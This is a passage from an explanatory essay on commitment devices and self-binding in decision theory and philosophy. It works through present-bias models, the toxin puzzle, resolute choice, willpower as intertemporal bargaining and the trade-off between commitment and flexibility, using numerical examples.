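| Delaying | uses an account that needs a fortnight's notice | spend it two weeks later |
| Hiding | has her sister move it to an account she can't identify | spend it if she finds it |
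| Changing preferences | learns to cook, so that restaurants tempt her less | spend it, with less wish to |
| Delegating | gives the only password to a friend | ask the friend |

A delay removes an option temporarily, which is enough if the temptation passes before the option returns. Ulysses, for example, needed his ropes only until the ship was out of earshot of the Sirens.

Hiding can keep a person from wanting an option or from knowing how to take it. The sailors with wax in their ears were free to steer for the island, but they never heard the song that would have made them want to. Nora may want the money badly and not know how to get it. Not knowing how often makes an option slower or harder to take without removing it. If a safe has a four-digit code and each attempt takes five seconds, somebody who has forgotten the code can open it in 14 hours at most.

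Changing a preference is not a binding move, even if it works very well, because it leaves the person's options unchanged. Verbeek mentions hypnotherapy and drugs that would make Ulysses unreceptive to the Sirens, and treats them as techniques of self-management.

Everyday tricks often mix these kinds. Schelling (1980) mentions people who put the alarm clock across the room, so that turning it off takes more effort, and people who set their watches ahead, hoping to fool themselves. He also describes the Christmas account, in which a bank puts "ceremonial barriers" between customers and their own money. Elster (1979) gave a similar list and thought that changing rewards and changing preferences were usually the most useful methods, because making an act physically impossible, as Ulysses did with ropes, tended to demand too great a sacrifice.

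### When a penalty amounts to removal

Suppose Ulysses leaves a large sum with a friend, who may keep it if Ulysses enters the bar. Verbeek describes this as a way of managing Ulysses's later preferences. In the passages Rothwell quotes, Elster counts similar arrangements as changing the set of available options. For example, a smoker who has told his friends he is giving up can still smoke, but no longer without sarcastic comments.

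The disagreement comes from how finely one describes an option. If options are acts, such as "go into the bar", the deposit removes none of them. If options include their consequences, the deposit replaces "go in and keep the money" with "go in and lose the money". But by that description, a shop that raises the price of cigarettes by a penny removes "smoke at the old price", and a friend who rewards Ulysses for coming in removes "go in without a present". Every change in the payoffs would change the option set. It is clearer to treat options as acts and say that a penalty changes only the payoffs. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, likewise mentions changes to the choice situation and changes to the incentives separately. On this usage, a penalty is a commitment device but not a binding move.

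A large enough penalty can still have the same effect as removal. Collins's *Commitment* gives the example of a smoker with present bias, who gives extra weight to whatever is immediate. Smoking is worth 5 to her at the time, and good health later is worth 8. When she chooses, she halves the value of everything later, so she compares 5 with 4 and smokes. If she has staked something worth 5 that she will lose later if she smokes, she halves that loss too, and smoking is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. That is less than 4, so she refrains.

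Any stake above 2 would have been enough, because half the stake has to exceed the difference between 5 and 4. Whether the stake is 3 or 3,000, she doesn't smoke and never pays, so in advance the arrangement is worth exactly as much to her as one that makes smoking impossible. With a stake of 1, smoking is still worth 4.5, so she smokes and loses the stake, which leaves her worse off than if there had been no penalty.

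The equivalence also depends on her expecting to pay. If she thinks a referee would report her only one time in four, the stake has to be above 8, and raising it beyond what she has to lose doesn't help. Collins set deadlines of this kind during a PhD, with stakes such as a $500 payment to the National Rifle Association, and missed one of them, so the option of missing a deadline had evidently stayed open.

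A penalty is therefore equivalent to removing the option if the later self is certain to incur it and would always give it more weight than the gain from the act. A ban and a fine differ when the agent can't be sure how large that gain will be. A £50 fee for withdrawing the money in Nora's account would leave her £950 to spend, while a £1,000 fee would still let her make the withdrawal but leave her nothing.

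### The cheapest way back

Removal is rarely absolute either, since a locksmith can open the drinks cabinet and engineers can rebuild a bridge. The strength of a binding move depends on the easiest way to reverse it. Let *r* be how much the later self would mind going through with that reversal, and let *g* be how much it would gain from having the option again. The move holds if *r* is greater than *g*.

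Suppose that in October Nora would value getting her password back at 40. Guessing it would take years, and she would rate the embarrassment of persuading her friend at 25. But the bank's website will send a new password to her phone, a nuisance she would rate at 1. So *r* is 1, and she spends the money however firm her friend is. If she registers her friend's phone with the bank instead of her own, *r* rises to 25, which is still less than 40. If she also gives the friend a deposit worth 20, which the friend keeps if Nora ever asks for the password, *r* rises to 45 and the arrangement holds.

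The timing of the burden also matters. A later fine has to be worth more than 2 to stop Collins's smoker, but the burden of overcoming an obstacle on the spot only has to exceed 1, because she gives an immediate burden its full weight.

Some arrangements can be reversed without penalty. Collins describes Beth, who assigns a value of 6 to an evening of television and 4 to exercise, including its later benefits. She decides to allow herself a massage, worth 3, only if she exercises, which raises the total value of exercising to 7. But nothing prevents her from watching television and having the massage anyway, for a total of 9. Collins says that this is not strictly a commitment device because Beth could cheat, though people are often good at keeping such rules.

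When somebody else holds the key, one way to undo the binding is to get their consent. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Rothwell discusses, considers a drinker who gives his car keys to a friend. Waldron objects that the friend is not really a causal mechanism, since the arrangement depends on the friend's judgement at midnight, which the drinker doesn't control. Rothwell answers that this lack of control is the point. Her answer seems right, but it leaves open what might change the friend's mind. A sensible friend who ignores pleading may still give way if the drinker's child falls ill, which makes the friend less binding than a time lock but possibly more useful.

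Ulysses's sailors could have untied him in a minute, which is why the order he gave them mattered as much as the ropes.

The baker's contract was irrevocable by assumption. Suppose instead that her customers can release her, and that a price war is worth 2 to them altogether. Once the newcomer has opened, being released would raise her payoff from 1 to 4. She can pay the customers 2.5 to release her and keep 1.5, so both sides are better off. The newcomer can foresee this deal, so he opens. Her contract deters him only if the customers would want more than 3 to release her.

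By 2000, Elster had withdrawn his suggestion that a society binds itself by adopting a constitution, partly because a society can amend its constitution or ignore it. Rothwell replies that this takes the image of tied hands too literally. The difficulty of reversing a rule supports her. A rule that only a two-thirds majority can change will stop a majority of 55% but not one of 70%, so it binds some legislatures and not others.

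### Deleting an edge from a plan

Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, express these ideas mathematically by representing a plan as a graph with no cycles. Each node is a situation, and each edge is an action that leads to another situation. In one version, every edge carries a reward. The agent travels from a start to a finish, and at each node it multiplies the reward on the next edge by *b*, a number above 1 that measures its present bias. The agent is sophisticated, so it allows for the same bias at later nodes. A commitment device changes the graph before the agent sets out, and the device closest to a binding move deletes an edge. For example, a deadline deletes the edge for doing the task late.

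One of their examples is a fan-shaped graph. In an invented version, a woman owns a bottle of wine that she can drink at any one of five Christmases, and it would be worth 10, 19, 36, 68 or 130 to her, depending on the year. She counts immediate pleasure double. At the fourth Christmas she would drink it, because 2 × 68 = 136 is more than 130. At the third, she would know that waiting leads only to 68, which is less than 2 × 36 = 72, so she would drink it then. For the same reason she would drink it at the second (38 against 36), and so she drinks it at the first (20 against 19). She gets 10 instead of the 130 she would have had by waiting until the fifth.

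She can prevent this by deleting one edge. If she makes it impossible to drink the wine at the fourth Christmas, the last temptation and three years away, then waiting at the third leads to 130, so she will wait at each of the first three. If she instead rules out drinking it at the first Christmas, she will drink it at the second and get 19.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare deletion with two other devices. The agent can pay at the start to increase later rewards. This would work for the wine, but in some graphs it still leaves the agent with an exponentially small share of the best total. The agent can also add a bypass, an edge with no reward that leads past the temptations, as Ulysses's lecture leads past the bar. In a graph with *n* nodes, bypasses can always secure at least 1/(*bn*) of the best total. In a version where the agent bears costs on the way to a final reward, they show that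 placing rewards along the route can require almost twice the total reward needed if the agent could delete edges.

An agent who could delete any number of edges would keep only the best path and collect its full total. The main guarantee for deletion concerns smaller changes. If *n* is greater than *b*, then for any *k* above 2 there is a set of at most 2/*k* of the edges whose deletion secures at least 1/*n*<sup>*k*</sup> of the best total. With *k* = 10, the agent deletes no more than a fifth of the edges. In a fan with 1,000 nodes and *b* = 2, this raises the guaranteed share of the best total to one part in 10<sup>30</sup>, whereas without deletion the agent might collect as little as one part in about 10<sup>300</sup>. Even this share is tiny, so the theorem is a lower bound for the worst graphs rather than a prediction of what an agent will collect. In the wine example, deleting one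 of the nine edges recovers the whole 130.

In the model, a deleted edge stays deleted, but a real wine cellar has a lock that can be opened, and each way of opening it is another edge with its own cost. If the cheapest way costs her *r* immediately, then at the fourth Christmas she will compare 2 × (68 − *r*) with 130, and she will keep the wine until the fifth if *r* is more than 3.

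## Whether a decision can bind without removing an option

Nora could also decide in September, without a commitment device, to leave her £1,000 alone until December. The account would stay open, withdrawing the money would cost her nothing, and in October she would want to spend it as much as ever. People often make and keep decisions like this, but it is hard to say what difference the decision makes in October.

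Andreou presents the difficulty as a dilemma. If Nora still prefers in October to leave the money alone, all things considered, she would have left it alone without the earlier decision, so the decision was redundant. If by then she prefers to spend it, keeping to the decision means choosing the option she likes less, which seems irrational.

Yet someone who always follows her present preference can do badly by her own standards. In Andreou's example, a person must save small amounts often while she is young to retire comfortably. On each payday she would rather leave the saving to her later selves. If enough of them save, her contribution makes no difference, and if too few do, it is wasted. So she never saves, although all her selves would prefer everyone saving a little to nobody saving. This is a prisoner's dilemma whose players are one person at different times. A commitment device could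 solve it, but Andreou suggests that if rational people can keep to a decision unaided, devices are needlessly roundabout, and only people who are irrationally irresolute need them.

### Plans

One way out of the dilemma is to deny that Nora has a choice in October. Verbeek discusses Scott Shapiro's claim that a genuine decision makes the alternative unavailable, which would make deciding a binding move. Verbeek objects that this explains why Nora cannot spend the money, when the question was why she should not. It would also mean that weakness of will could never overturn a decision. If Nora did spend the money, Shapiro would have to say that she had never really decided.

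The philosopher Michael Bratman leaves her option set as it was. He holds that a decision changes what she can reasonably deliberate about. Bratman (2009), in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, describes how people settle on partial plans in advance and fill them in as time goes by. His argument, as Verbeek presents it, runs roughly as follows:

1. People have too little time and information to work out every choice from scratch when it arrives.
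2. They do better if they settle some questions early and leave the details for later.
3. A plan saves them this work only if they don't keep reopening it.
4. Without new information, it is therefore reasonable to leave a plan alone and to dismiss options that conflict with it.

Someone who has decided to attend a conference thinks about trains and hotels rather than the faculty meeting on the same day, although she could still go to the meeting.

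To cover changes of preference, Verbeek adds that people may have reason to distrust their later judgement. He compares Ulysses outside the bar with Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls disgusting and expects to feel differently in a few years. Ulysses thinks his friends' singing may cloud his judgement, so he has reason to decide now. Mark has no such reason, because what is good for him will really have changed. Nora is like Ulysses if she only has a sudden craving for restaurants in October, and she should then keep to her plan. But if she was merely being stingy in September, she is like Mark, and the argument gives her no reason to keep to it.

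Many philosophers object that if deciding to do something is a reason to do it, people can create reasons out of nothing, and even a foolish decision would give them a reason to carry it out. John Broome replies that a decision creates no reason, only a requirement either to carry it out or to give it up. That avoids the objection, but Nora can satisfy the requirement by giving up her decision.

Verbeek accepts that decisions sometimes create reasons. Suppose a mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, Peter and Jane. She decides to give it to Peter if a coin lands heads and to Jane if it lands tails. When it lands tails, fairness requires her to give the treat to Jane. If she had chosen the opposite rule, fairness would have required her to give it to Peter. Her decision does create a reason, but she had no preference between the children, and a much weaker reason is enough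 to break a tie than to outweigh what Nora wants in October.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman relies less on reasons than on habits. A person often keeps to a plan because she never thinks of reconsidering it, and this habit can be good even if it occasionally leads her wrong. Bratman limits the argument to avoid "rule-worship", which means following a useful rule even when breaking it is clearly better. The argument supports Nora as long as she doesn't reopen the question, but if she is already standing outside a restaurant doing sums, the habit has failed.

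### Resolutions

According to Liberman's *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016), Richard Holton thinks that people who give in to temptation have usually changed their minds about what is best. A smoker who has come to think one more cigarette is a good idea can no longer rely on her judgement to resist it. Holton therefore takes a resolution to consist of two intentions, in her case one to stop smoking and one not to reconsider the first. If she never reconsiders, her judgement has no chance to shift. Not reconsidering takes willpower, which Holton regards as a skill that people can build up by practice and exhaust by overuse.

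Liberman argues that temptation will undermine the second intention as easily as the first. Temptation makes the smoker feel that she has a reason to smoke, and a reason to do something is normally an equally strong reason to take the only sensible means of doing it. Since the smoker can't sensibly smoke without first reopening her decision, whatever makes the cigarette attractive makes reopening the decision equally attractive. Liberman would replace the second intention with a desire to keep the first, because she thinks such a desire can block temptation in a way that an intention can't.

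She seems right about a smoker who is already deciding whether to smoke. Her argument is weaker for someone who has learned to leave the room before seeing any reason to smoke, and much of willpower may consist of such habits.

A person can also fail to keep a decision without reconsidering it. In *How Temptation Works*, Schwenkler imagines deciding to finish a section of a paper before he teaches at noon. He fetches coffee, answers emails, reformats his bibliography and ends the morning with one new paragraph and a footnote. He never changes his mind about writing, but each interruption seems compatible with his decision because the decision didn't settle exactly what keeping it required. Similarly, someone who has given up drinking on weekday evenings may tell himself that a small glass doesn't count. An account that nobody can open before December protects Nora from this kind of failure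 too, because it stays closed however she interprets her decision.

### Resolute choice

Edward McClennen and David Gauthier go further and defend resolute choice even for someone who has reconsidered her plan and now prefers something else. In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) argues that the standard theory of rational choice leaves people with second-best results because it treats rules only as maxims, never as real constraints. Resolute Ulysses's two-point advantage over sophisticated Ulysses is an example of what people lose under the standard theory.

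The later self still needs a reason to cooperate. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that the later self has its own incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when resolute choice gives the best result within the person. Suppose Nora would pay a bank £50 in September to lock away her £1,000 if she couldn't rely on herself in October. In October she would rather have an unlocked £1,000 that she leaves alone than a locked £950, so both selves gain if she is resolute.

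But by October, paying for the lock is no longer an option. She has already saved the £50, and she now chooses between £1,000 in December and £1,000 today. She was glad that her September self trusted her, but being glad doesn't give her a reason to live up to that trust.

Gauthier would have her make a different comparison. Mintoff (2022), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational*, states his condition: it is rational to keep a commitment if one expects one's life to go better than it would have gone without any commitment. MacIntosh (2022), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing*, sets out the argument for it, which comes down to four premises:

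1. The aim of rational choice is for one's life to go as well as possible.
2. The right way to deliberate is whichever way makes one's life go best, and this need not mean choosing the best action each time.
3. It is rational to intend an action only if one can expect that it will be rational to do it.
4. It is never rational to act on an intention if one expects to end up worse off than if one had never formed it.

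Gauthier's test separates assurances from threats by comparing the result of carrying them out with the result of never having made them. If Bennett's player *a* promises to cooperate and keeps its word, it gets 1, whereas without the promise *b* would have refused and *a* would have got 0. So *a* should keep its promise, even though it could now get 2 by exploiting *b*. If *b* knows that *a* reasons like this, *b* will trust it, and *a* can save the bank's fee of 0.3. The baker's threat fails the test. If the newcomer opens anyway, a price war gives the baker 1, and she would have had 4 if she had never threatened him. She should therefore back down, and the newcomer can work that out in advance.

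The argument depends mostly on its second premise. The best way of deliberating to have may still sometimes recommend a bad action. A patient who always follows her doctor's orders will probably live longer, but that doesn't make it rational to swallow a pill she knows is the wrong one. Once *a* has the money, *b* has already trusted *a*, and nothing *a* does can change that. The benefit also depends on *b* being able to tell how *a* deliberates, since an *a* that only appeared to reason as Gauthier recommends would get 2.

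### Deciding again

Luca Ferrero doubts that an earlier decision can bind a later self. Ferrero (2022), in *The Structures of Temporally Extended Agents*, points out that people can exercise their powers only in the present. In September Nora can lock an account or form an intention, but she can't directly make herself do anything in October. In his dissertation, *Making Up One's Self* (2002), he had already concluded that a decision doesn't restrain later conduct, change the later situation or provide a reason to act as planned. On this view, Nora's decision determines what she does in October only if she makes it again from scratch then.

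Ferrero doesn't think this makes planning pointless. If Nora can assume that she will be as rational in October as she is now, she can predict what she will decide and organise her other affairs around it. If she can't, she can give herself a reason to choose well, for example by paying a deposit on a January holiday. She also doesn't have to repeat all her thinking in October, because she can adopt her September assessment if she still endorses it.

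This conflicts with an ordinary belief about intentions. Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, holds that forming an intention makes it rational to follow through, even if one would abandon the intention on reconsidering it. He admits that this is hard to understand, because one would expect the perspective of the person acting to determine what is rational for her. His solution is that someone who commits herself expects to be "swept along" by the story she is telling about herself. Ferrero avoids the puzzle by giving up the belief, but then a decision alone doesn't help Nora when she most wants it to. If she decides again in October, with the preferences she has then, she will spend the money, so she still needs a device.

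### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) tests these accounts with a thought experiment that rules out every device. A billionaire offers you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you a million dollars by morning if, at midnight, you intend to drink it the following afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin, and you can change your mind after the money reaches your bank, hours before you would drink it.

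You don't intend to drink the toxin if you plan to change your mind after midnight. You could form the intention by giving yourself another reason to drink. Kavka suggests arranging that, if you don't drink, your assets go to your least favourite political party or a hitman kills you. The billionaire's contract forbids such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting.

Suppose the million is worth 100 to you and a day's illness −1. You would get 99 if you intended to drink and did, 100 if you intended to drink and then didn't, and 0 if you never had the intention. Backward induction starts with tomorrow afternoon. By then the money will be in your account or not, and drinking can only make you ill, so you won't drink. You know this tonight, so you can't intend to drink, and you get 0.

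Kavka concludes that people can't intend whatever they like, any more than they can believe whatever they like. Intentions are dispositions to act, and people base them on reasons for the action. The million-dollar prize gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but you have no reason to drink it. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* (Rudy-Hiller 2019) describes a continuing dispute among philosophers over whether the puzzle reveals metaphysical or rational constraints on forming intentions. *On the Rationalist* (2009) attributes to Kavka the claim that nobody can form the intention, although in 1983 he allowed that it might only be extremely difficult.

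By Gauthier's test, you should drink. Drinking leaves you with 99, and without the intention you would have had 0. Since you can expect drinking to be rational, you can intend it and collect the money. McClennen's resolute chooser would do the same. No other answer earns you more, but this one requires you to swallow the toxin the next afternoon, when the million is already in the bank and you have nothing more to gain. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare contain the objection that such strong resolution makes a person too much like a machine locked into a plan.

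Bratman adds a no-regret condition to his account of the stability of plans. Without it, he might have to agree with Gauthier, since you learn nothing new after midnight. In the lecture notes, the condition is that you would be glad at the end if you kept to the plan and would regret it if you didn't. The plan to drink the toxin fails both parts, because you would be ill for no purpose if you drank it and rich and well if you didn't. Nora's plan passes, assuming that in December she would be glad to have the £1,000 and sorry if she had spent it. Bratman can therefore support keeping to a decision against temptation without recommending that you drink the toxin.

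The condition makes much depend on how people feel afterwards. If Ulysses stayed on the island and the song never lost its charm, he might never regret it. His decision to sail on would then fail the second part, although his is the standard case of temptation. Hinchman (2010), in *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self*, also appeals to a self who looks back on both the decision and the action, but he is interested specifically in regret about whether one was right to trust oneself.

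Holton's two intentions don't help much with the toxin, even if you manage not to ask yourself between midnight and the afternoon why you are going to drink it. A resolution is worth having because it protects a sound judgement from later distortion, and here your judgement isn't distorted. You can already see tonight that you will have no reason to drink. On Ferrero's view, you would have to decide again tomorrow afternoon and can predict that you would decide against drinking. The contract forbids the preparations he would normally recommend.

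### Promises to oneself

Kavka mentions in passing that a promise to yourself might win you the million, but only if you were one of those "strange people" who never release themselves from such promises. Most people would let themselves off. The same thought underlies an old argument that nobody can owe anything to himself. If I owe someone a duty, that person can release me from it. So if I owe it to myself, I can release myself whenever I like, and a duty I can cancel at will is no duty. Thomas Hobbes wrote that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound". Paul Schofield more recently compared such a person to a prisoner who holds the keys to his own handcuffs.

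In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab argues that a duty can bind someone who has the power to cancel it. By "bind", Schaab means that the duty gives the person a reason to comply. Suppose you have promised to drive a friend home from the airport, and you know she would let you off if you asked. You still have the duty until you ask, so you would wrong her if you just didn't turn up.

Self-release may also be harder than it looks. Schaab cites Yuliya Kanygina, who thinks a person can release herself from a duty not to harm herself only if she endorses doing so on reflection. A leading scientist who injects herself with an experimental drug after careful thought has released herself, while a medical student who does it in a fit of bravado has not. Schaab's own proposal is that people owe some duties to themselves in a particular role. Someone who is both a philosopher and a gamer may owe it to himself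 as a philosopher to work on a paper. He can release himself only as a philosopher, and merely wanting to play video games isn't a motive he has in that role.

Schaab supports this with a series of cases. In the first, a man wants to play games today, but in two months he will wish he had worked on his philosophy paper. Suppose he owes it to this later self, the philosopher, to work, and only the philosopher can release him. The duty still seems to bind him if the philosopher can travel back in time to release him in person, or can send the release by telepathy. In the last case, the gamer and the philosopher are the same man at the same time, and he is directly aware of any release he gives himself as a philosopher. Schaab argues that he is no less bound, since the release still has to come from his point of view as a philosopher.

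The last step is the doubtful one. The man can't decide by telepathy what his later self will say, but he can take up the philosopher's point of view whenever he wants. Schaab can reply that the man won't find the wish to play there. But he may well find something that serves just as well, such as the thought that a rested philosopher writes better papers. Whether he is bound then depends on how honest he is about his motives, and temptation tends to affect that honesty. The argument also shows only that present selves can bind themselves if duties to later selves bind in the first place, and Schaab raises serious difficulties for the view that they do.

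Even if Schaab is right, a self-promise gives a person only a reason to keep it. A strict rule about release doesn't make playing harder, because the gamer can play without being released. He would wrong himself by doing so, but that will stop him only if he minds it more than he wants to play.

### Willpower as a bargain

The psychiatrist George Ainslie explains how a decision could affect later choices without any duty or special kind of rationality. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* summarises his view of willpower as a bargain among a person's successive selves, enforced by self-prediction. Someone who has resisted temptation before can expect to resist again. Each time she gives in, she has evidence that she will give in again, and so less reason to hold out.

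Collins's example of a smoker who halves the value of everything later shows how a decision could bind without removing an option. If she considers tonight alone, she smokes, because a cigarette is worth 5 to her now and the later health she would give up is worth only 4 after halving. But suppose she believes that she will do the same tomorrow as she does tonight. Abstaining tomorrow is worth 4 to her now and smoking tomorrow is worth 2.5, so a lapse tonight would gain her 1 tonight and lose her 1.5 tomorrow, and she abstains. Tonight's choice needn't be such strong evidence of what she will do later. If a lapse lowered her chance of abstaining by ten percentage points on each of the next ten evenings, she would still expect to lose 1.5 in total.

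In Ainslie's account, her prediction about her own behavior affects her next choice. Tomorrow she will abstain only if she still expects to abstain afterwards, and a lapse tonight could destroy that expectation. This is a reply to the objection that tonight's cigarette is merely a sign of what she will do tomorrow, and that avoiding a bad sign doesn't improve anything. A similar dispute surrounds Newcomb's problem.

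For the same reason, the bargain can fail completely. If she expects to smoke tomorrow whatever she does tonight, she considers only tonight. She compares 5 with 4 and smokes, and her expectation proves correct. Two smokers with identical tastes could therefore settle into opposite patterns, and neither would be making a mistake given what she expects. The bargain would also fail if she knew which evening would be her last chance to smoke. She would smoke that evening whatever she had done before, so she would have no reason to abstain the evening before, and so on back to the first. Trust between Bennett's unbound system and its principal failed in the same way.

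A successful bargain can become too rigid. Suppose a cigarette at her daughter's wedding would be worth 12 to her. Weeks beforehand, she would plan to smoke it, since 12 is more than 8. At the wedding, smoking is worth 12 and abstaining 4, a difference of 8. But if she has ten more evenings ahead and expects a single lapse to end her abstinence, she would lose 15 by smoking, so she refuses a cigarette that she would have allowed herself in any sensible plan. She could make an exception for weddings if she were sure she wouldn't later extend it to birthdays and then to Fridays.

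*Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes a similar trap for people who think of themselves as hard-working. Charlie stays up late because she would feel guilty about going to bed after an unproductive day, and the late night spoils the next day too. Dean stays up because he doesn't believe he would work tomorrow even if he went to bed early. Suppose Dean gets 2 from each late night, 3 from each early one and 0 from each idle day, and there is always a 90% chance of another day. He expects that a single early night would break his streak and leave him idle from then on. He stays up because late nights give him an expected total of 20, while one early night followed by idleness gives him 3. If he went to bed early every night and kept working, he would get 30.

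Dean's distrust rests on a threat that his later selves have no reason to carry out. If he went to bed early once, the next day he could get 3 by doing so again and 0 by being idle. He would choose the second early night even if he expected to be idle every day after that. His pattern is therefore not a subgame perfect equilibrium, and trying one early night might be enough to end it.

The smoker who expects to fail is in a worse position. If she abstains one evening but still expects to smoke from then on, she will compare 5 with 4 the next evening and smoke. She needs a record of abstaining to change that expectation, but until she has one, she will prefer to smoke each evening. A commitment device that got her through the first few weeks could give her that record.

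## Changing preferences and the demand for commitment devices

A device that kept cigarettes out of reach for a few weeks would help the smoker only because her preferences change every evening. If they never changed, and nobody else's choices depended on hers, she could not gain by losing an option, at least when she faces a finite sequence of choices. In some infinite problems, she could.

### An agent with stable preferences

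Suppose a woman is going out to dinner. She values fish at 10 and lamb at 7, and she will value them the same way when she orders. A menu with both dishes is worth 10 to her, because she will have the fish. Removing the lamb would leave that value unchanged, while removing the fish instead would lower it to 7. An agent like this values a set of options at the value of its best member, so adding an option can't lower the set's value.

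If a person solves a longer series of choices by backward induction, adding an option anywhere in the decision tree also either raises the value she calculates for the start or leaves it unchanged.

If she isn't sure what she will want, she has a reason to keep both dishes available. Say she is equally likely to be in the mood for either, and values the dish she wants at 10 and the other at 4. A restaurant that serves only one of them is worth 7 to her on average, and one that serves both is worth 10. Dean (2022), in *Temptation and Self Control*, a set of lecture slides, gives the general formula for the value of an option set *A*:

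*U*(*A*) = Σ μ(*s*) max *u*(*x*, *s*)

Here μ(*s*) is the chance that she will be in state *s*, *u*(*x*, *s*) is the value of option *x* to her in that state, and she picks the best *x* in *A* in each state.

Dean's slides also describe an experiment by Dean and McNeill, who paid 124 people to do addition problems. One contract paid 20 cents for 20 sums and nothing extra for more. Another paid 40 cents for 50 sums and nothing for fewer, and a flexible contract combined the two. About 35% of the participants strictly preferred flexibility, while only 6% preferred to have one of the options removed. Those who preferred the flexible contract to the 50-sum one also made use of it, since 37% of them did the low number of sums, compared with 9% of the others.

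### Present bias and the right fine

Economists often describe a changing ranking with two numbers, β and δ. At date *t*, the agent values a stream of results as

*u*<sub>*t*</sub> + β(δ*u*<sub>*t*+1</sub> + δ²*u*<sub>*t*+2</sub> + …)

The number δ is an ordinary discount for each period of delay. The number β, which lies between 0 and 1, is an additional discount on everything that isn't immediate. If β is 1, the weights shrink by the same proportion each period, which is Strotz's condition for sticking to a plan. If β is lower, the weights drop by an extra amount between the present period and the next, and that extra drop moves forward as time passes. Collins's smoker, who halved the value of everything later, had a β of 0.5 and a δ of 1.

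Suppose Ines has the same β and δ and is deciding whether to book a dental appointment for next month. The appointment will cause her 6 units of discomfort on the day and bring her 8 units of benefit later. A month ahead, she halves both, so the appointment is worth 0.5 × (8 − 6) = 1 and she books it. On the day, she halves only the benefit, so going is worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 and she stays at home.

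If the dentist charged her 2 on the spot for missing the appointment, going and staying at home would both be worth −2. A fine of 2 is therefore the smallest that would make her go, assuming that she goes when she is indifferent. If the dentist sent the bill a month later, she would also count the fine at half its value, so it would have to be 4.

Suppose there is also a chance *q* that something urgent comes up at work that day, in which case going would cost Ines 12. She can ask her sister to drive her to the dentist even if she objects on the day, or she can agree to the fine. The table shows the results as Ines sees them in advance, omitting the β that multiplies all of them.

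| Arrangement | Going costs 6 | Going costs 12 | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Her sister drives her there | 2 | −4 | 2 − 6*q* |
| Fine of 2 on the day | 2 | −2 | 2 − 4*q* |

Compulsion is worth having only if *q* is below 1/3, because her sister would take her to the dentist even on a bad day. The fine is worth having if *q* is below 1/2, since on a bad day she can pay it and go to work. A fine of 4 that arrives a month later is no better than compulsion, because on a bad day she loses 4 either way.

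These limits assume that she never gets the money back. Suppose the dentist instead took 4 from her on the day and returned it a month later. On the day she would count this as a loss of 4 − 2 = 2, which is enough to get her there, but in advance she would count it as no loss. She would want this arrangement for any *q* below 1.

### Commitment and flexibility

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study the same trade-off for a person deciding how much to save. She wants many options because she expects to learn something about her needs before she spends, but she also wants to limit them because she expects temptation. They look for the best subset of everything she could afford and find that it always requires a minimum level of savings.

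An example shows why. Suppose Nora has £900 for October and November, and her β is 0.5. She doesn't know yet whether October will be a cheap, an ordinary or an expensive month. The table shows how much she would spend in October. (The amounts assume logarithmic utility, with October's spending counting half as much as November's in a cheap month, as much in an ordinary one and twice as much in an expensive one.)

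| October | Best, seen in advance | No rule | Must save £300 | Must save £400 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cheap | £300 | £450 | £450 | £450 |
| Ordinary | £450 | £600 | £600 | £500 |
| Expensive | £600 | £720 | £600 | £500 |

A £300 minimum on her monthly savings can't do any harm, since even in an expensive month she would have wanted, in advance, to save that much. Raising the minimum to £400 brings her closer to the best amount in an ordinary month, but leaves her with too little to spend in an expensive one. Whether the higher minimum is worth it depends on how often expensive months occur.

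Nora would do better still with a rule that let her spend £600 only in expensive months. But if only she knew which months were expensive, she would call an ordinary October expensive. Amador and colleagues therefore treat the earlier self as an employer who has to rely on the reports of a worker, the later self. They point out that without temptation, it would be best to have no rule.

A little uncertainty is enough to make compulsion a bad idea. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) consider an action whose cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Compulsion is then worthwhile only if the agent is more likely to be wrong not to act than right not to. Suppose the later benefit is 0.8 and β is 0.8. Without compulsion, she acts whenever the cost is below 0.64. She is wrong not to act when the cost is between 0.64 and 0.8, a 16% chance, and right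 not to act when it is higher, a 20% chance. She should therefore refuse compulsion, even though she knows she will sometimes give in. If β were 0.7, she would be wrong 24% of the time, and compulsion would be worthwhile.

### Misjudging the later self

These calculations assume that the agent knows her own β. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin extended the model in 2001 to people who don't. A partially naive person believes that her later self will act on β̃ (read "beta tilde"), a number higher than her true β. Someone whose β̃ equals her β is fully sophisticated, and someone whose β̃ is 1 expects no present bias.

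Suppose Ines can set her own fine. She wants the smallest one that will work, because she will lose the money on bad days. Her true β is 0.5, but she thinks it is 0.55. She expects going to be worth −6 + 0.55 × 8 = −1.6 when the day comes, so she sets the fine at 1.6. Going is actually worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 that day, so she stays at home and pays the fine, which leaves her worse off than if she had no device.

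John (2018) argues in *When Commitment Fails* that this danger is general. For a yes-or-no decision, any naivety leads people to choose a penalty that is too small to work, so even a slight error in self-knowledge can do substantial harm. Ines was wrong by only 0.05, and she paid the whole fine.

Self-knowledge can also make people less interested in devices. Suppose the chance of a bad day is 0.6. If Ines knows her β is 0.5, she knows she needs a fine of 2. Its average value is 2 − 4 × 0.6 = −0.4, so she turns it down. If she thinks her β is 0.7, she expects a fine of 0.4 to be enough. She values that fine at 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56 and accepts it, although it won't get her to the dentist even on a good day. If she thinks her β is 0.8, she expects to go to the dentist without a fine and sees no need for one. So the people who ask for a device may be neither those with the worst problem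 nor those who understand it best.

### Paying to resist

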